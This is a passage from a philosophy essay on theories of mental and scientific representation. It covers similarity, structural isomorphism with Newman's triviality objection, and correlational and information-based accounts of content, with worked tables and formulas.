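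In the argument from variety, Suárez concludes that no single relation is the means of representation in every case. Engineers who use a scale model of a bridge, he says, rely on similarity between two physical objects. With a graph of the bridge they rely on isomorphism, since a sheet of paper has little else in common with a bridge. His other examples are the billiard-ball model of a gas and an equation for the state of a quantum particle. Poznic is unconvinced, partly because Suárez never makes the notion of means very clear. One engineer might study the scale model's structure and another its ratio of height to length, and Poznic sees no reason why a broad notion of similarity should not cover both. He has a point, but the broader the notion is, the closer it comes to making everything similar to everything else.

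Four further arguments concern constituents. The logical argument is Goodman's, illustrated with different paintings. Velázquez's portrait of Pope Innocent X represents the Pope, but it doesn't represent itself, and the Pope doesn't represent the portrait. Francis Bacon later painted a variation on the Velázquez. Suárez takes Bacon's canvas to represent the earlier painting and not the Pope, so representation is not always transitive. Because isomorphism is transitive, this example counts against isomorphism in particular. Poznic accepts that the argument shows similarity to be insufficient.

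The argument from misrepresentation has two parts. The first concerns what Suárez calls mistargeting. Suppose a stranger looks like the man in a portrait of Innocent X. Anyone who takes the portrait to represent the stranger is mistaken, but if similarity were enough for representation, they would be right. The second part concerns inaccuracy. Newtonian mechanics, without Einstein's corrections, gives slightly wrong values for the motions of the planets. Suárez grants that similarity can make sense of a model that leaves things out, but he thinks it can't make sense of one that gives wrong values, since it offers no guide to how far off they are.

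Poznic's reply on inaccuracy seems right, though limited. Similarity comes in degrees, and scientists already attach margins of error to their predictions. If a woman is 1.81523 metres tall, "1.80 metres" is accurate enough when only the first two digits matter, but not when the third matters too. Somebody has to decide how many digits matter, and Poznic concedes that a theorist who wants to leave people's purposes out cannot give this reply.

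Suárez then argues that similarity is not necessary for representation. If any shared property counts, every representation is similar to its target, but so is everything else. If only relevant properties count, the theorist needs a test of relevance, and defining them as "the respects in which A represents B" would be circular. Suárez also gives the counterexamples of Picasso's *Guernica*, which has no obvious relevant similarity to the things it represents, and an equation, whose ink marks look nothing like the moving particle it describes. Poznic replies that the research question determines which properties are relevant, and that *Guernica* is not a piece of science. The equation, on Poznic's account, specifies a mathematical structure that may well be similar to the target even if the ink isn't.

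The argument from non-sufficiency holds that similarity is not enough for representation. If a graph of the Forth Rail Bridge matches the bridge perfectly, the bridge matches the graph just as well. The match therefore cannot explain why the graph represents the bridge and not the other way round.

According to Poznic, Gabriele Contessa thinks these arguments work only against theories of *faithful* representation. Roughly, a map represents a town for someone who can use it to draw conclusions about the town, and represents it faithfully if those conclusions are true. This reading suits the Newtonian example, but it suits the example of the stranger less well, since the portrait might be perfectly accurate about his face and still not be a portrait of him.

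### What users contribute

In *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation*, Suárez stops looking for the constituents of representation and instead proposes two conditions that any scientific representation must meet. The vehicle must have "representational force", a capacity to lead a competent and informed user to think of the target. It must also allow such users to draw specific inferences about the target. Force depends on how people intend to use the vehicle, so a spiral staircase can represent a spring in one lesson and the structure of DNA in another.

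Suárez includes the condition about inference because force alone is too easy to establish. Suppose someone declares a sheet of paper to be the sea and two pens lying on it to be ships. By pushing the pens around, she can work out that the ships' paths may cross and the ships may collide. If she had made the pens the sea and the paper the ships, she would have learned much less. Suárez does not say that his two conditions are sufficient, and he doesn't think any informative set of sufficient conditions exists.

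Poznic objects that the inferences need explaining too. He says it would be a miracle to reach correct claims about a target by studying a model that was nothing like it. This is a good reason to think that similarity explains why some models succeed, but a weaker reason to think that it makes them representations, because Suárez does not require the conclusions of the inferences to be true. Suárez gives the example of a photograph of himself waving a Union Jack at a royal parade. A well-informed viewer might properly infer that he is British, even though he is not.

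Ronald Giere, the best-known defender of similarity in this debate, also thinks a model needs a user to represent anything. On his view, scientists use a model to represent something by stating in which respects, and how closely, the two are similar. They might state, for example, that the positions and velocities of the earth and moon are very close to those in a two-particle Newtonian model. This seems to remove the triviality, since only the stated respects count.

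Toon gives a counterexample. A customer has inspected one car in a showroom and asks about another. The salesperson says not to bother looking at it, because it came off the same production line. The customer concludes that the second car is like the first in engine size, fuel consumption and top speed. She has specified the respects in which the cars are similar and she has a purpose, but she is only comparing them, and neither car represents the other.

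Toon thinks that resembling a target isn't enough to make something a model of it, even if it also denotes the target as a name does. A teacher might pick toy blocks at random to stand for molecules, and a pupil might notice that the block for methane has the same four-cornered shape as the molecule. The teacher can agree, and even write the similarity down, but still use the block as an arbitrary marker. The block becomes a model of the molecule's shape only when people start to interpret its shape as information about methane.

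Toon calls accounts like Giere's "derivative" because they explain how models represent by appealing to something that already represents, such as a scientist's statement or intention. That is fine in a theory of models, but a theory of thought must at some point explain representation without such an appeal. If the horse unit's firing represented horses only because someone had singled out the respects in which firing is like a horse, we would still need to explain how that person could think about horses.

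### States that nobody interprets

So the debate about models carries over to the mind only in part. The arguments that similarity is insufficient carry over best, because they apply whether the vehicle is a canvas or a neuron. A neural state that resembles a horse also resembles that horse's twin, and the horse resembles the neural state without representing it. The usual solution, appealing to someone's intention, doesn't carry over. A painter's intention can settle which man a portrait is of, but nobody intends a neuron's firing to be about anything.

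The arguments that similarity is unnecessary are weaker when applied to neurons. *Guernica* and the equation can represent their subjects without any obvious likeness because people have learned to read paintings and mathematics. A neuron has no such readers, so it may need some objective match with the world instead. The argument from variety doesn't apply directly either, since Suárez defines the means of representation by what a reasoner actively considers. At most it suggests that different neural systems may also rely on different relations.

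Astobiza (2025) builds on the contrast in *Neural representations* by distinguishing representations that people make for a purpose, such as maps and equations, from those that arise within a nervous system and guide its activity. He argues that Suárez's theory suits only the first sort, and notes that Suárez himself set aside the question of how humans evolved a capacity for mental images. Astobiza thinks matching structure is often necessary in the brain. Neighbouring points in the visual field, for example, correspond to neighbouring places in parts of the visual system. He also cites recordings of grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced spots as an animal moves. When the fixed relations between groups of these cells briefly broke down, the animals could no longer navigate accurately, although the downstream decision-making circuits were intact.

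This is decent evidence that one kind of neural representation depends on a match in structure. Suárez could accept it, since he never denied that such matches are common, only that every representation needs one. But it is not evidence that a match is enough. Astobiza's own conditions for a neural representation also include a causal link with the target at some stage, the ability to operate when the target is absent, and a role in guiding behaviour. The grid cells also share only a pattern of relations with the room, and their firing does not otherwise resemble it.

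### Ott's return to literal likeness

One recent theory defends something close to literal likeness, though only for conscious perception. Ott (2016), in *Phenomenal Intentionality and the Problem of Representation*, starts from the view that what a perception is about depends on what it is like to have it, not on its causes or history. Anyone who holds this view needs a relation that depends only on how the experience and the object are in themselves, and Ott argues that resemblance is the only candidate. He invites readers who find resemblance absurd to treat his argument as a reason to reject the view he started from.

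Ott limits resemblance to intrinsic properties, which a thing has regardless of anything outside it. Mass is roughly intrinsic, while weight depends on where the thing is. Gloucester cheese and the square root of 75 have something in common, he says, because both have just served as examples, but that isn't an intrinsic property of either. When Jane looks at a black cube, her experience has a certain "cube-ishness", and it represents the cube's shape because the cube has that property too.

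The restriction rules out silly similarities but not ordinary ones. Two cars from the same factory share many intrinsic properties, and Ott agrees that it would be absurd to say that each represents the other. He answers that resemblance is meant to explain only *what* a representation represents, and that something else explains why a state is a representation at all. Perhaps only conscious states can be representations, or only experiences that change systematically as the perceiver moves. Either condition would exclude the cars. It would also solve the symmetry problem, because the cube resembles Jane's experience but isn't the kind of thing that can represent. But it is this added condition, rather than the restriction on properties, that solves both problems.

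The restriction to intrinsic properties has to exclude more when the question is which content an experience has, and it is not strict enough to do so by itself. Being a cube or a sphere is just as intrinsic as being a cube, so Watanabe's counting argument applies again. Ott replies that Watanabe counted predicates, whereas his own theory concerns real properties of the world. Given Blumson's results, Ott would need to say which properties are real. He also suggests that the properties that matter are the ones that capture our attention. That is plausible as psychology, but attending to a shape looks very much like representing it. Ott could say that a property is salient when it has more effect than others on what the perceiver then thinks and does. The theory would then depend on both likeness and how the rest of the system uses the experience.

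Ockham's problem of the twins also returns, since every black cube shares the relevant properties with Jane's experience. Ott accepts some of this. He says that any theory that ties content to what a subject can notice from the inside will have trouble with perfect duplicates, but that few other places match Jane's whole surroundings over several minutes.

Ott's account of error relies on the same idea. If the boulder under Jane's hand feels the wrong shape, her experience can still be about the boulder because it gets other things right, such as the boulder's distance and its contact with her hand. But distance and contact are relations, not intrinsic properties of the boulder. Ott might answer that the experience resembles the whole scene, including the hand, since he allows relations within a thing to count. On his view, an experience that gets nothing right, such as a hallucination of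 a pink elephant, misrepresents no object, and he thinks this is the correct result.

The theory's biggest problem is its claim that an experience shares a property with a cube. Nothing in Jane's head need be cubical, and Ott says that experiences do not have shapes in the way that boulders do. They have them in another way, which he calls "objective being", a phrase he borrows from Descartes, and he admits that much about it remains obscure. This is close to Aquinas's view that colour is in the air only "intentionally". The theory is false if the experience has the cube's shape in the ordinary sense, so it needs a special sense, and we have to know what that sense is before we can tell which things have the shape.

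The theory also doesn't extend far beyond conscious perception. Ott takes no position on whether other thoughts get their content in the same way. Literal likeness does little to explain the content of states that are not conscious. The horse unit's firing isn't brown and has no legs, and the cow also has the intrinsic properties that the neuron does share with a horse, such as containing carbon.

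## Why shared structure is easy to find, and how to restrict it

The relations among several neural states may match the relations among several things in the world, even though neurons bear little resemblance to those things. Suppose one of a shepherd's neurons fires ten times a second when he looks at a lamb, twenty when he looks at a ewe and thirty when he looks at a ram. The neuron fires faster for larger animals, so the order of its firing rates matches the order of their sizes.

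O'Brien calls this kind of match second-order resemblance and contrasts it with first-order resemblance, in which the vehicle and the object share properties. He adapts the terms from the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman, who wrote about "second-order isomorphism" in 1970.

Second-order resemblance avoids an objection that Cummins raised in 1989. If thoughts are brain states that represent by likeness, a thought about a red ball seems to require something red and round in the brain. O'Brien agrees that this rules out first-order resemblance as the general basis of mental content. But second-order resemblance requires only that two systems share a pattern of relations, which they can do without sharing the physical properties that produce it. On this view, Crathorn's soul need not change colour to represent a coloured thing.

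Stephen Palmer developed the idea in 1978, and Cummins defended a version of it in 1996, as did O'Brien and Jon Opie in 2004. In *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning* (1991), Chris Swoyer argued that several seemingly different kinds of representation all depend on such a match. He later read Leibniz's "expression" in the same way.

Shepard also had experimental evidence, described in *The Allegory of Isomorphism* (Isaac, 2019). People saw two flat pictures and judged whether both showed the same solid object, turned to different angles. The time they took increased linearly with the angle between the two views. So differences in how long the mental process takes match differences in angle between the views, whatever the parts of a mental image turn out to be. This is good evidence that the match exists, but not that the match makes the image an image of that object.

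A more exact definition comes from Shea, and Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, adopts it. Vehicles with a relation *V* among them correspond structurally to objects with a relation *H* among them when some function *f* maps the vehicles onto the objects so that, for all *a* and *b*,

*V*(*a*, *b*) if and only if *H*(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)).

If *f* is also one-to-one, the correspondence is an isomorphism. O'Brien's definition is looser, since it requires only some of the objects and some of the relations to match.

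### Newman's proof

Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, showed that even isomorphisms are easy to find. He begins with a group of people, some of whom know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two people who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, although being joined by a line is nothing like knowing each other.

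Here both relations existed, or at least made sense, before anyone compared them. Newman's proof works by dropping that condition.

1. Take some vehicles with a relation *R* among them, and a set of objects with the same number of members. Assume nothing about how the objects are related.
2. Choose any one-to-one map *f* that pairs every vehicle with an object and leaves no object over.
3. Define a relation *S* among the objects by stipulating that *S* holds between *f*(*a*) and *f*(*b*) exactly when *R* holds between *a* and *b*.
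4. It follows at once that, for every *a* and *b*, *R*(*a*, *b*) if and only if *S*(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)). So *f* is an isomorphism.

Step 3 is legitimate because each object is paired with exactly one vehicle, so the definition gives one answer for every pair of objects. If the vehicles have several relations, we repeat step 3 for each relation. If there are more objects than vehicles, we use only as many objects as there are vehicles. *Is Structure Not Enough?* (Votsis 2003) proves this more general result. The construction fails only if there are fewer objects than vehicles.

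The shepherd's three firing rates, from slowest to fastest, are *p*, *q* and *r*. The relation "slower than" holds from *p* to *q*, from *q* to *r* and from *p* to *r*. The objects in this example are a boat, an egg and a bell. There are six one-to-one maps between the rates and the objects, and step 3 gives a relation for each map.

| *p* | *q* | *r* | The relation *S* holds from |
|---|---|---|---|
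| boat | egg | bell | boat to egg, egg to bell, boat to bell |
| boat | bell | egg | boat to bell, bell to egg, boat to egg |
| egg | boat | bell | egg to boat, boat to bell, egg to bell |
| egg | bell | boat | egg to bell, bell to boat, egg to boat |
| bell | boat | egg | bell to boat, boat to egg, bell to egg |
| bell | egg | boat | bell to egg, egg to boat, bell to boat |

All six maps are isomorphisms. Two of them pair the slowest firing rate with the boat, two with the egg and two with the bell. If a state represented whatever it corresponds to under some isomorphism, each firing rate would represent all three objects.

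The relations in the last column are relations in the usual mathematical sense, though they may look like a cheat, because a relation is just a set of ordered pairs. Three objects form nine ordered pairs (counting each object paired with itself), so there are 2⁹ = 512 such relations among them. Six of these are strict orders, which rank the objects without ties, and the table lists those six. The earlier reordering that matched the boats in the harbour to the firing of the horse unit used the same construction.

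The logician Jeff Ketland applies the result to representation in a blog post, *Structural Representation Again*. Suppose a model represents the world whenever it is isomorphic to some relations in the world. Then the model represents the world if and only if the world contains enough things. Ketland remarks that physics would then be nothing more than counting.

### What Russell could not say

Newman was writing about scientific knowledge, not how thoughts get their content. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell had argued that we can infer the structure of the physical world from our perceptions, but not what the world is like in itself. For example, if we hear notes of different pitches, we can infer that the stimuli form a series in some respect, but not in which respect. Newman answered that any collection of things has any structure you like under *some* relation, provided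 the collection is the right size. Russell's theory would therefore leave us knowing only how many things there are.

Requiring the relation to be real would have helped Russell little. Newman calls a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between. The relations in the table above are fictitious in this sense, but a trivial relation need not be. Suppose that four events are named *a*, α, β and γ, and that we want a relation linking *a* to each of the others and linking nothing else. "Has a name from a different alphabet" is such a relation, and it is not fictitious. To exclude it, Russell would have had to say that the true relation is important and this one trivial. Newman could see no way to compare the importance of relations when all we know of them is which things they link.

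That argument depends on Russell's limits on knowledge, and a psychologist doesn't have to accept those limits. She can measure the sheep as well as the firing, and she can say that the relation she has in mind is relative size. Newman's mathematics therefore carries over to theories of mental representation, but his case against "important" relations does not carry over directly. (Some philosophers do think the objection threatens theories of mind. *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) turns it against every theory on which perceiving a thing is partly a matter of being affected by it.)

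### Choosing the relation in advance

The standard repair is to count only relations that exist independently of the attempt to find a match. Ketland's version admits only relations that are natural in David Lewis's sense, which are far fewer than the sets of pairs. Ketland's example of an unnatural property is being an electron or a cheese sandwich. Other theorists might admit only physical relations, or only relations that make a causal difference.

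Suppose a theorist chooses the relation "taller than" in advance, ten people all differ in height, and a neuron has ten firing rates. There are 3,628,800 one-to-one maps from the rates to the people (10!, or 10 × 9 × 8 × ... × 1). Only one preserves the order, because the lowest rate has to go with the shortest person, the next lowest with the next shortest, and so on. For three rates and three people, one map in six works, whereas in Newman's construction all six did. For *n* items, one map in *n*! works.

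How much of an improvement this is depends on what the theory requires. If it requires only that *some* map preserve the order, the requirement is no harder to meet than before, since any two strict orders of ten items have the same structure and one of the 3,628,800 possible pairings always preserves it. The requirement becomes demanding if something else settles which rate goes with which person, for example if each person produces one of the rates by walking into view. A pairing that arose by chance would then have a 1 in 3,628,800 chance of matching the order of heights. A pairing settled in this way could also be nearly right, with only the two tallest people swapped, which gives the theory at least the beginnings of an account of error.

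Even when the relation is fixed, some structures can be mapped onto each other in more than one way. Newman mentions a society of four in which A knows B, B knows C, C knows D, D knows A, and nobody else is acquainted. We can draw this society as a ring of four dots. Eight of the 24 ways to assign the people to the dots preserve acquaintance, so the ring doesn't determine which dot stands for A. A can take any of the four dots and B either dot next to A's, which settles where C and D go.

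A restriction to physical relations also excludes very little when there are few vehicles. Artiga discusses a cell in a cricket's ear that is on when a hunting bat's ultrasound is present and off otherwise. Suppose the cell's firing rate is fifty times higher when it is on than when it is off, and the ultrasound's frequency is 20,000 times that of ordinary background noise. Both relations are physical, and mapping "on" to the ultrasound and "off" to the background noise preserves the structure. There are only two one-to-one maps between two states and two sounds, so one of them was bound to work.

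Artiga challenges the hope that structural correspondence will separate map-like representations from mere detectors, mechanisms that respond to one kind of stimulus. The cricket's cell is a detector, yet it meets the condition of structural correspondence. The usual response is to add that the system must exploit the correspondence, which Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, in *Structural representations*, call the "fuel of success". But this requirement goes beyond structure because it concerns how the correspondence is used.

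### Which ten things?

Once the theorist has chosen ten people and their heights, the match pairs each firing rate with a person, but it doesn't explain why the rates have anything to do with those people or with height. The rates also have the same structure as ten boats ordered by distance from the quay, or ten eggs ordered by weight. These relations aren't gerrymandered, so the repair doesn't exclude them.

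Specifying the people but not the relation is also not enough. The same ten people may differ in age and weight as well as height, and each order can run in either direction. With three orders and their reverses, up to six maps preserve some natural order. The third-slowest firing rate might correspond to the third-shortest person, the third-youngest or the third-heaviest.

In a more awkward example from Votsis, somebody paints a line between every two people who are acquainted and between no others. Acquaintance and being joined by a painted line are different relations, and both are real, but they link exactly the same pairs of people. Comparing structures therefore could not show which relation a drawing of dots and lines depicts.

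Requiring more shared structure rules out some matches. Suppose three dots on a map are 3, 4 and 5 centimetres apart, and the map must keep distances in proportion. The dots match three towns that are 30, 40 and 50 kilometres apart, but not most other sets of three towns. They also match any three ships or trees that form a triangle of the same shape. So a detailed structure may have few matches in practice, but the theory can't guarantee only one.

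Physics has examples in which the shared structure is both detailed and natural. A pendulum on a small swing and an ideal electric circuit with a coil and a capacitor both obey the equation

*x*″ = −ω²*x*,

where *x* is the displacement of the pendulum or the charge on the capacitor, *x*″ is its acceleration (or the corresponding rate of change for the charge), and ω sets how quickly it oscillates. If the two have the same ω, then each can serve as a model of the other. Wallace (2024), in *Learning to Represent*, cites this pair as a common objection to the view that isomorphism is enough for representation. Wallace's other example is an equation that physicists use for the wandering of a pollen grain and economists use for share prices.

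O'Brien finds the same problem in a thermostat, where a strip of two metals bends as the air in the room cools. The curvatures of the strip match the temperatures of the air, but they also match anything else with the same organisation. His solution is to tie the strip to the air through the thermostat's dispositions to behave rather than through the match.

Restricting the relations therefore rules out made-to-order matches, in which a theorist defines the relation after choosing the map, but it still leaves too many ready-made matches. Whitmyer (2000), in *Isomorphism in mind*, similarly argues that realism about properties is too weak a constraint for a theory on which isomorphism suffices for representation, and describes a stronger sort of realism. The restriction also leaves the problem of direction unsolved, since the inverse of an isomorphism is also an isomorphism.

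### Replies from the philosophy of science

Russell wrote to Newman in April 1928 and, on the usual reading, admitted he had been wrong to say that we know only the structure of the physical world. Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, thinks a crucial "not" is missing from the letter. Isaac reports that Russell now offered a particular relation, "co-punctuality", roughly the overlap of events in space and time. Russell thought it might hold among our perceptions and that we could also perceive it, so we would know more about it than which things it relates.

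Rudolf Carnap made a similar proposal in the same year. He admitted only "founded" relations, which he described as natural and open to experience, and suggested that foundedness might be a basic concept of logic. Bueno and Meier (2019), in *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection*, object that logical notions apply universally, so a logical notion of foundedness could not exclude any of the unwanted relations. They keep founded relations but treat them as empirical. They say a scientist has to specify which physical system a theory is about and which relations in it people can observe or detect. Their example is a theory of collisions, whose objects are particles with masses and with velocities before and after impact. Whether anything in the world has the required structure is then a substantial question. They accept that, on this account, scientific knowledge is no longer purely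 structural.

That seems acceptable for a philosopher of science. It is much harder to accept for someone who wants to explain thought, because a person who can experience a relation can already represent it in some way. Founded relations might help to explain sophisticated thoughts, given a separate account of how experience gets its content.

Votsis argues that structural claims can be informative despite Newman's result. We can work out that 133 plus 123 is 256 without observing anything, but someone who combines a heap of 133 stones with another of 123, counts them all and gets 256 has still learned something about the stones, and might have miscounted. Similarly, set theory supplies every structure that a collection of a given size could have, but we need observation to find out which of these structures the relations we observe have.

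Bueno and Meier quote Peter Ainsworth's reply that "eggs is eggs" would be no more important if somebody had discovered it by observation. They answer that the structure of a physical system is contingent and "eggs is eggs" is not. Their argument is the stronger one, but the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Newman agreed that a claim about the structure of "a given, definite, relation" can be important, and Votsis concedes that it is uninformative to say only that some relation or other has a certain structure. Newman and Votsis disagree about whether Russell's sort of realist is entitled to say more. Votsis thinks so, because such a realist starts from relations among things we observe and infers that their unobserved causes have the same structure.

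Votsis also accepts that this method won't exclude every unintended interpretation of a theory. Drawing on W. V. Quine, he argues that nothing else would either, so realists have to live with some of them. That may be tolerable in physics, because our predictions are no worse if we can't tell electrons from something else with exactly the same structure. It is less tolerable in a theory of mental content, because a mental representation can be wrong only if its content is fairly definite.

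### Isomorphism as allegory

Isaac thinks the triviality objection rests on a confusion, which he explains by comparison with allegory. *Animal Farm* is a story about animals and also an account of political power. Each level has to make sense in its own terms, but not every detail of the story has a political meaning. He says claims of isomorphism also work on two levels. At the conceptual level, the claim is that a vehicle's parts and relations mirror those of its target. At the mathematical level, one can build exact models of both and prove that the models match. The confusion is to assume that a feature of one mathematical model must also belong to the thing modeled.

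Isaac uses an example from mathematics to show what goes wrong in Newman's construction. There are as many whole numbers as fractions, so the two sets can be mapped one-to-one. No such map preserves their usual order, because there is always another fraction between any two fractions, but no whole number between 2 and 3. One could invent a new order for the fractions that matched the order of the whole numbers. As Isaac says, that would persuade nobody that the fractions are ordered like the whole numbers, because the question was about their usual order.

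Isaac makes the same criticism of Hilary Putnam, who argued in 1988 that every physical system runs every program of a certain simple kind. One such program goes from state A to state B and back to A. A stone's physical condition changes slightly over three seconds. If we call its condition in the first and third seconds "A" and its condition in the middle second "B", the stone has run the program. Isaac replies that Putnam stipulated the states when he should have discovered them.

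Isaac holds that a claim of isomorphism makes sense only if both sides already have some structure, and that we should accept it only if there is a reason for the match, such as a mechanism that produces it. He illustrates this with the work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats in the late 1950s. They knew that signals from the retina reach these cells and assumed that the cells responded to something in the scene, but did not know what. Spots of light and dark had no effect. Then they pushed a slide too far into the projector, a line moved across the cat's view, and a cell fired. The cells turned out to respond to edges moving at particular angles. Hubel and Wiesel couldn't have discovered this by defining a convenient relation on the scene.

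Wallace raises a difficulty for any account of this kind. Strictly speaking, an isomorphism relates two mathematical structures, so to say that a model is isomorphic to a pendulum, one must already have described the pendulum as having certain parts and relations. Wallace thinks this circularity is harmless in physics, since we can only get at the world by representing it somehow. It is also harmless in a theory of mind if the description is only the theorist's way of picking out relations that the pendulum has anyway, but not if the thinker needs the description before his own states can be about the pendulum.

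Isaac's reply works well against made-to-order relations, and it doesn't need Lewis's assumption that some relations are objectively special. In science, he says, methods and the available mathematics limit which relations we consider. For mental representations, the limits come from physiology, ecology and evolution. He allows that the triviality objection may change form instead of disappearing, and for minds the question becomes how much those limits exclude. Hubel and Wiesel limited the relations that could turn up in their results by choosing the screen and the slides, but no experimenter makes that choice for a cat outside the laboratory.

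Much therefore depends on the mechanism, which excludes the boats in a distant harbour because they have no effect on the cat's cells. But the mechanism runs through the eye. When an edge moves across the screen, a band of light moves across the retina, passing through its positions in a corresponding order. Both movements are physical and help make the cell fire. Their shared structure gives no reason to say that the cell represents the edge rather than the light.

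## Correlation, information and causal theories

Perhaps a cell in a cat's brain is about an edge on a screen because the edge makes it fire. Dennis Stampe did much to revive this idea in 1977. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells his example of a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. As with Ockham's two similar men, causes settle which twin it shows, since likeness can't. The photograph is of Judy because she played the right part in producing it, roughly by standing in front of the camera. It would still be of Judy if it had come out badly and looked like neither twin.

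Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, gave three reasons for preferring causation to resemblance. Causation is part of the natural order if anything is, whereas resemblance may depend partly on the observer. Causation, unlike resemblance, is not symmetric. It also relates particular things, so if one tiger made a set of prints, another tiger didn't, however similar the two are.

Correlation has neither of the last two advantages. Fodor distinguishes the causal theory from a theory on which a state represents whatever we can learn about from it. We can learn about the weather from a barometer, but we can also infer from a storm that the barometer is low, and the weather doesn't represent the barometer. Similarly, someone who knows that Chairman Mao has a double can learn from Mao's portrait that the double is bald, though the portrait is only of Mao. Correlations make such inferences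 possible, so a purely correlational theory faces both problems.

But causes are very common too. Eliasmith (2000) points out in *How Neurons Mean* that when a dog causes someone's "dog" representation, the dog's ancestors and the photons that hit the retina also cause it. Unlike resemblance, causation also can't connect a picture to a unicorn, because merely possible things never cause anything. One reply is that a thought of a unicorn is built from thoughts of horses and horns, which do have causes. This reply is less helpful for Harry Potter, or for Vulcan, a planet that never existed.

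### Measuring correlation

The usual measure of how strongly two things correlate is their mutual information. For *X* and *Y* it is

I(*X*; *Y*) = Σ P(*x*, *y*) log₂ [P(*x*, *y*) / (P(*x*)P(*y*))],

where the sum runs over every combination of a value of *X* with a value of *Y*. It is zero when the two are independent and positive otherwise. The unit is the bit, which is the amount we learn from the toss of a fair coin. An equivalent definition is often easier to use: mutual information is our uncertainty about *Y* minus the uncertainty that remains, on average, once we know *X*. For a yes-or-no matter with probability *p*, the uncertainty is

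*h*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

Suppose horses appear in 10% of scenes, and the horse unit fires in 90% of those scenes and 10% of the rest. In a thousand scenes, we should expect the following.

| | Unit fires | Unit silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No horse | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

If the unit's content is *horse*, half of its firings are errors. It fires in 18% of scenes, so our uncertainty about whether it will fire is *h*(0.18), or about 0.68 bits. Once we know whether a horse is there, the uncertainty falls to about 0.47 bits in either case, because *h*(0.9) equals *h*(0.1). The unit therefore carries about 0.21 bits of information about horses. The measure is symmetric, so horses carry the same amount of information about the unit.

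Correlations of this size are common, because effects of the same cause correlate with each other. Suppose that flies also swarm in 90% of the scenes with horses and in 10% of the rest, and that they have no effect on the unit. Flies and firing then occur together in 81 of the 100 scenes with horses and in 9 of the other 900, or 90 scenes in all. So flies are present at half of the unit's 180 firings, but in only 18% of scenes overall. Flies are more probable when the unit fires, so by the standard given earlier the firing indicates them. It will also indicate straw, saddles and anything else that tends to occur with horses.

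A further result shows that the amount of information is a poor guide to what is a representation. Let *C* be a condition in the world, *X* the raw input that it produces at the eye, and *H* an inner state that *C* can affect only through *X*:

*C* → *X* → *H*.

Once we know *X*, then, *H* gives us no more information about *C*. There are two ways to divide up the information that *X* and *H* together carry about *C*:

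I(*C*; *X*, *H*) = I(*C*; *X*) + I(*C*; *H* | *X*)
I(*C*; *X*, *H*) = I(*C*; *H*) + I(*C*; *X* | *H*).

The last term in the first line is zero, for the reason just given, and the last term in the second line can't be negative. It follows that I(*C*; *H*) ≤ I(*C*; *X*). Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. The retina carries at least as much information about horses as the horse unit does, and the light entering the eye carries at least as much as the retina. If carrying the most information about horses were what made something a representation of horses, the light would have a better claim than any neuron. (The same limit applies to what a probe can find in the later layers of an artificial network.)

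Fred Dretske, who developed the best-known information-based theory of content, held that thought requires losing information. *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske 1983), a summary of his 1981 book, gives the example of a glance around a well-lit room with 28 people in it. The experience contains the information that there are 28 people, but the observer, who hasn't counted, doesn't believe that there are 28. Recognising something as an apple means keeping the information that it is an apple and discarding information about its size, colour and surroundings, so a device that passed on everything it received would recognise nothing. This is a sensible account of what later processing is for, but it leaves open which of the many conditions that correlate with an inner state the state is about.

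### Choosing the best correlation

Fodor finds that causal theories generally assume that a state is about whatever it correlates with best. He shows that, on this assumption, a state could never misrepresent anything.

Suppose that 60 of the horse unit's 90 false alarms are responses to cows on dark nights, and that the unit always fires in response to such cows. We can then compare three candidates for the unit's content.

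| Candidate content | Scenes that fit it | Firings that count as errors | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 100 | 90 | 0.21 bits |
| Horse or cow on a dark night | 160 | 30 | 0.44 bits |
| Whatever makes the unit fire | 180 | 0 | 0.68 bits |

The correlation improves each time the candidate content expands to cover more of the unit's mistakes. The last candidate fits perfectly, so the unit carries 0.68 bits about it, the maximum for a unit that fires in 18% of scenes. If a unit represents whatever it correlates with best, this unit never makes a mistake. This is the disjunction problem again, and the figures show that it doesn't depend on strange examples. It arises whenever a unit sometimes misfires and the theorist is free to choose how to describe what sets it off.

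A lower standard makes error possible again. Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018), in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, consider the theory that a belief has a certain content precisely when the two are positively correlated. The unit's firing raises the probability of a horse from 0.1 to 0.5, so *horse* qualifies as its content even though half of its firings are false. But all the candidates in the table also meet this standard, as do the flies. Sober and colleagues identify circumstances in which natural selection will lead organisms to form a belief with the content *X* instead of *X or Y*. Natural selection may well be the right way to choose between contents, but it is a further condition beyond correlation.

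### Dretske's demand for certainty

Dretske went to the opposite extreme. On his definition, a signal carries the information that something is a horse only if the probability that it is a horse is exactly 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given that knowledge alone. When the horse unit fires, the probability that a horse is there is only 0.5, so its firing does not carry that information.

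He had three reasons for setting the standard so high. First, with a threshold of 0.9, a signal could carry the information that an animal is a horse and the information that it is brown, but not that it is a brown horse, because two probabilities of 0.91 can combine to give only about 0.83. Second, information should survive copying. If *C* carries the information that *B*, and *B* carries the information that *A*, then *C* should carry the information that *A*, but with 0.91 at each step the probability can again fall to about 0.83. Third, any lower threshold would be arbitrary. If a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, someone who draws a ball without looking does not know that it is red.

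Critics doubt that nature contains many certainties. *Probability and information* (1983), a commentary on Dretske's book, stresses that scientific observation has errors that have no identifiable cause and cannot be eliminated. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, think it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to find two different natural states where one makes the other certain. Dretske replies that we always assess a signal against a background we take as fixed. A voltmeter's spring could turn as soft as putty, but engineers ignore that possibility, just as we call a refrigerator empty even though it is full of air.

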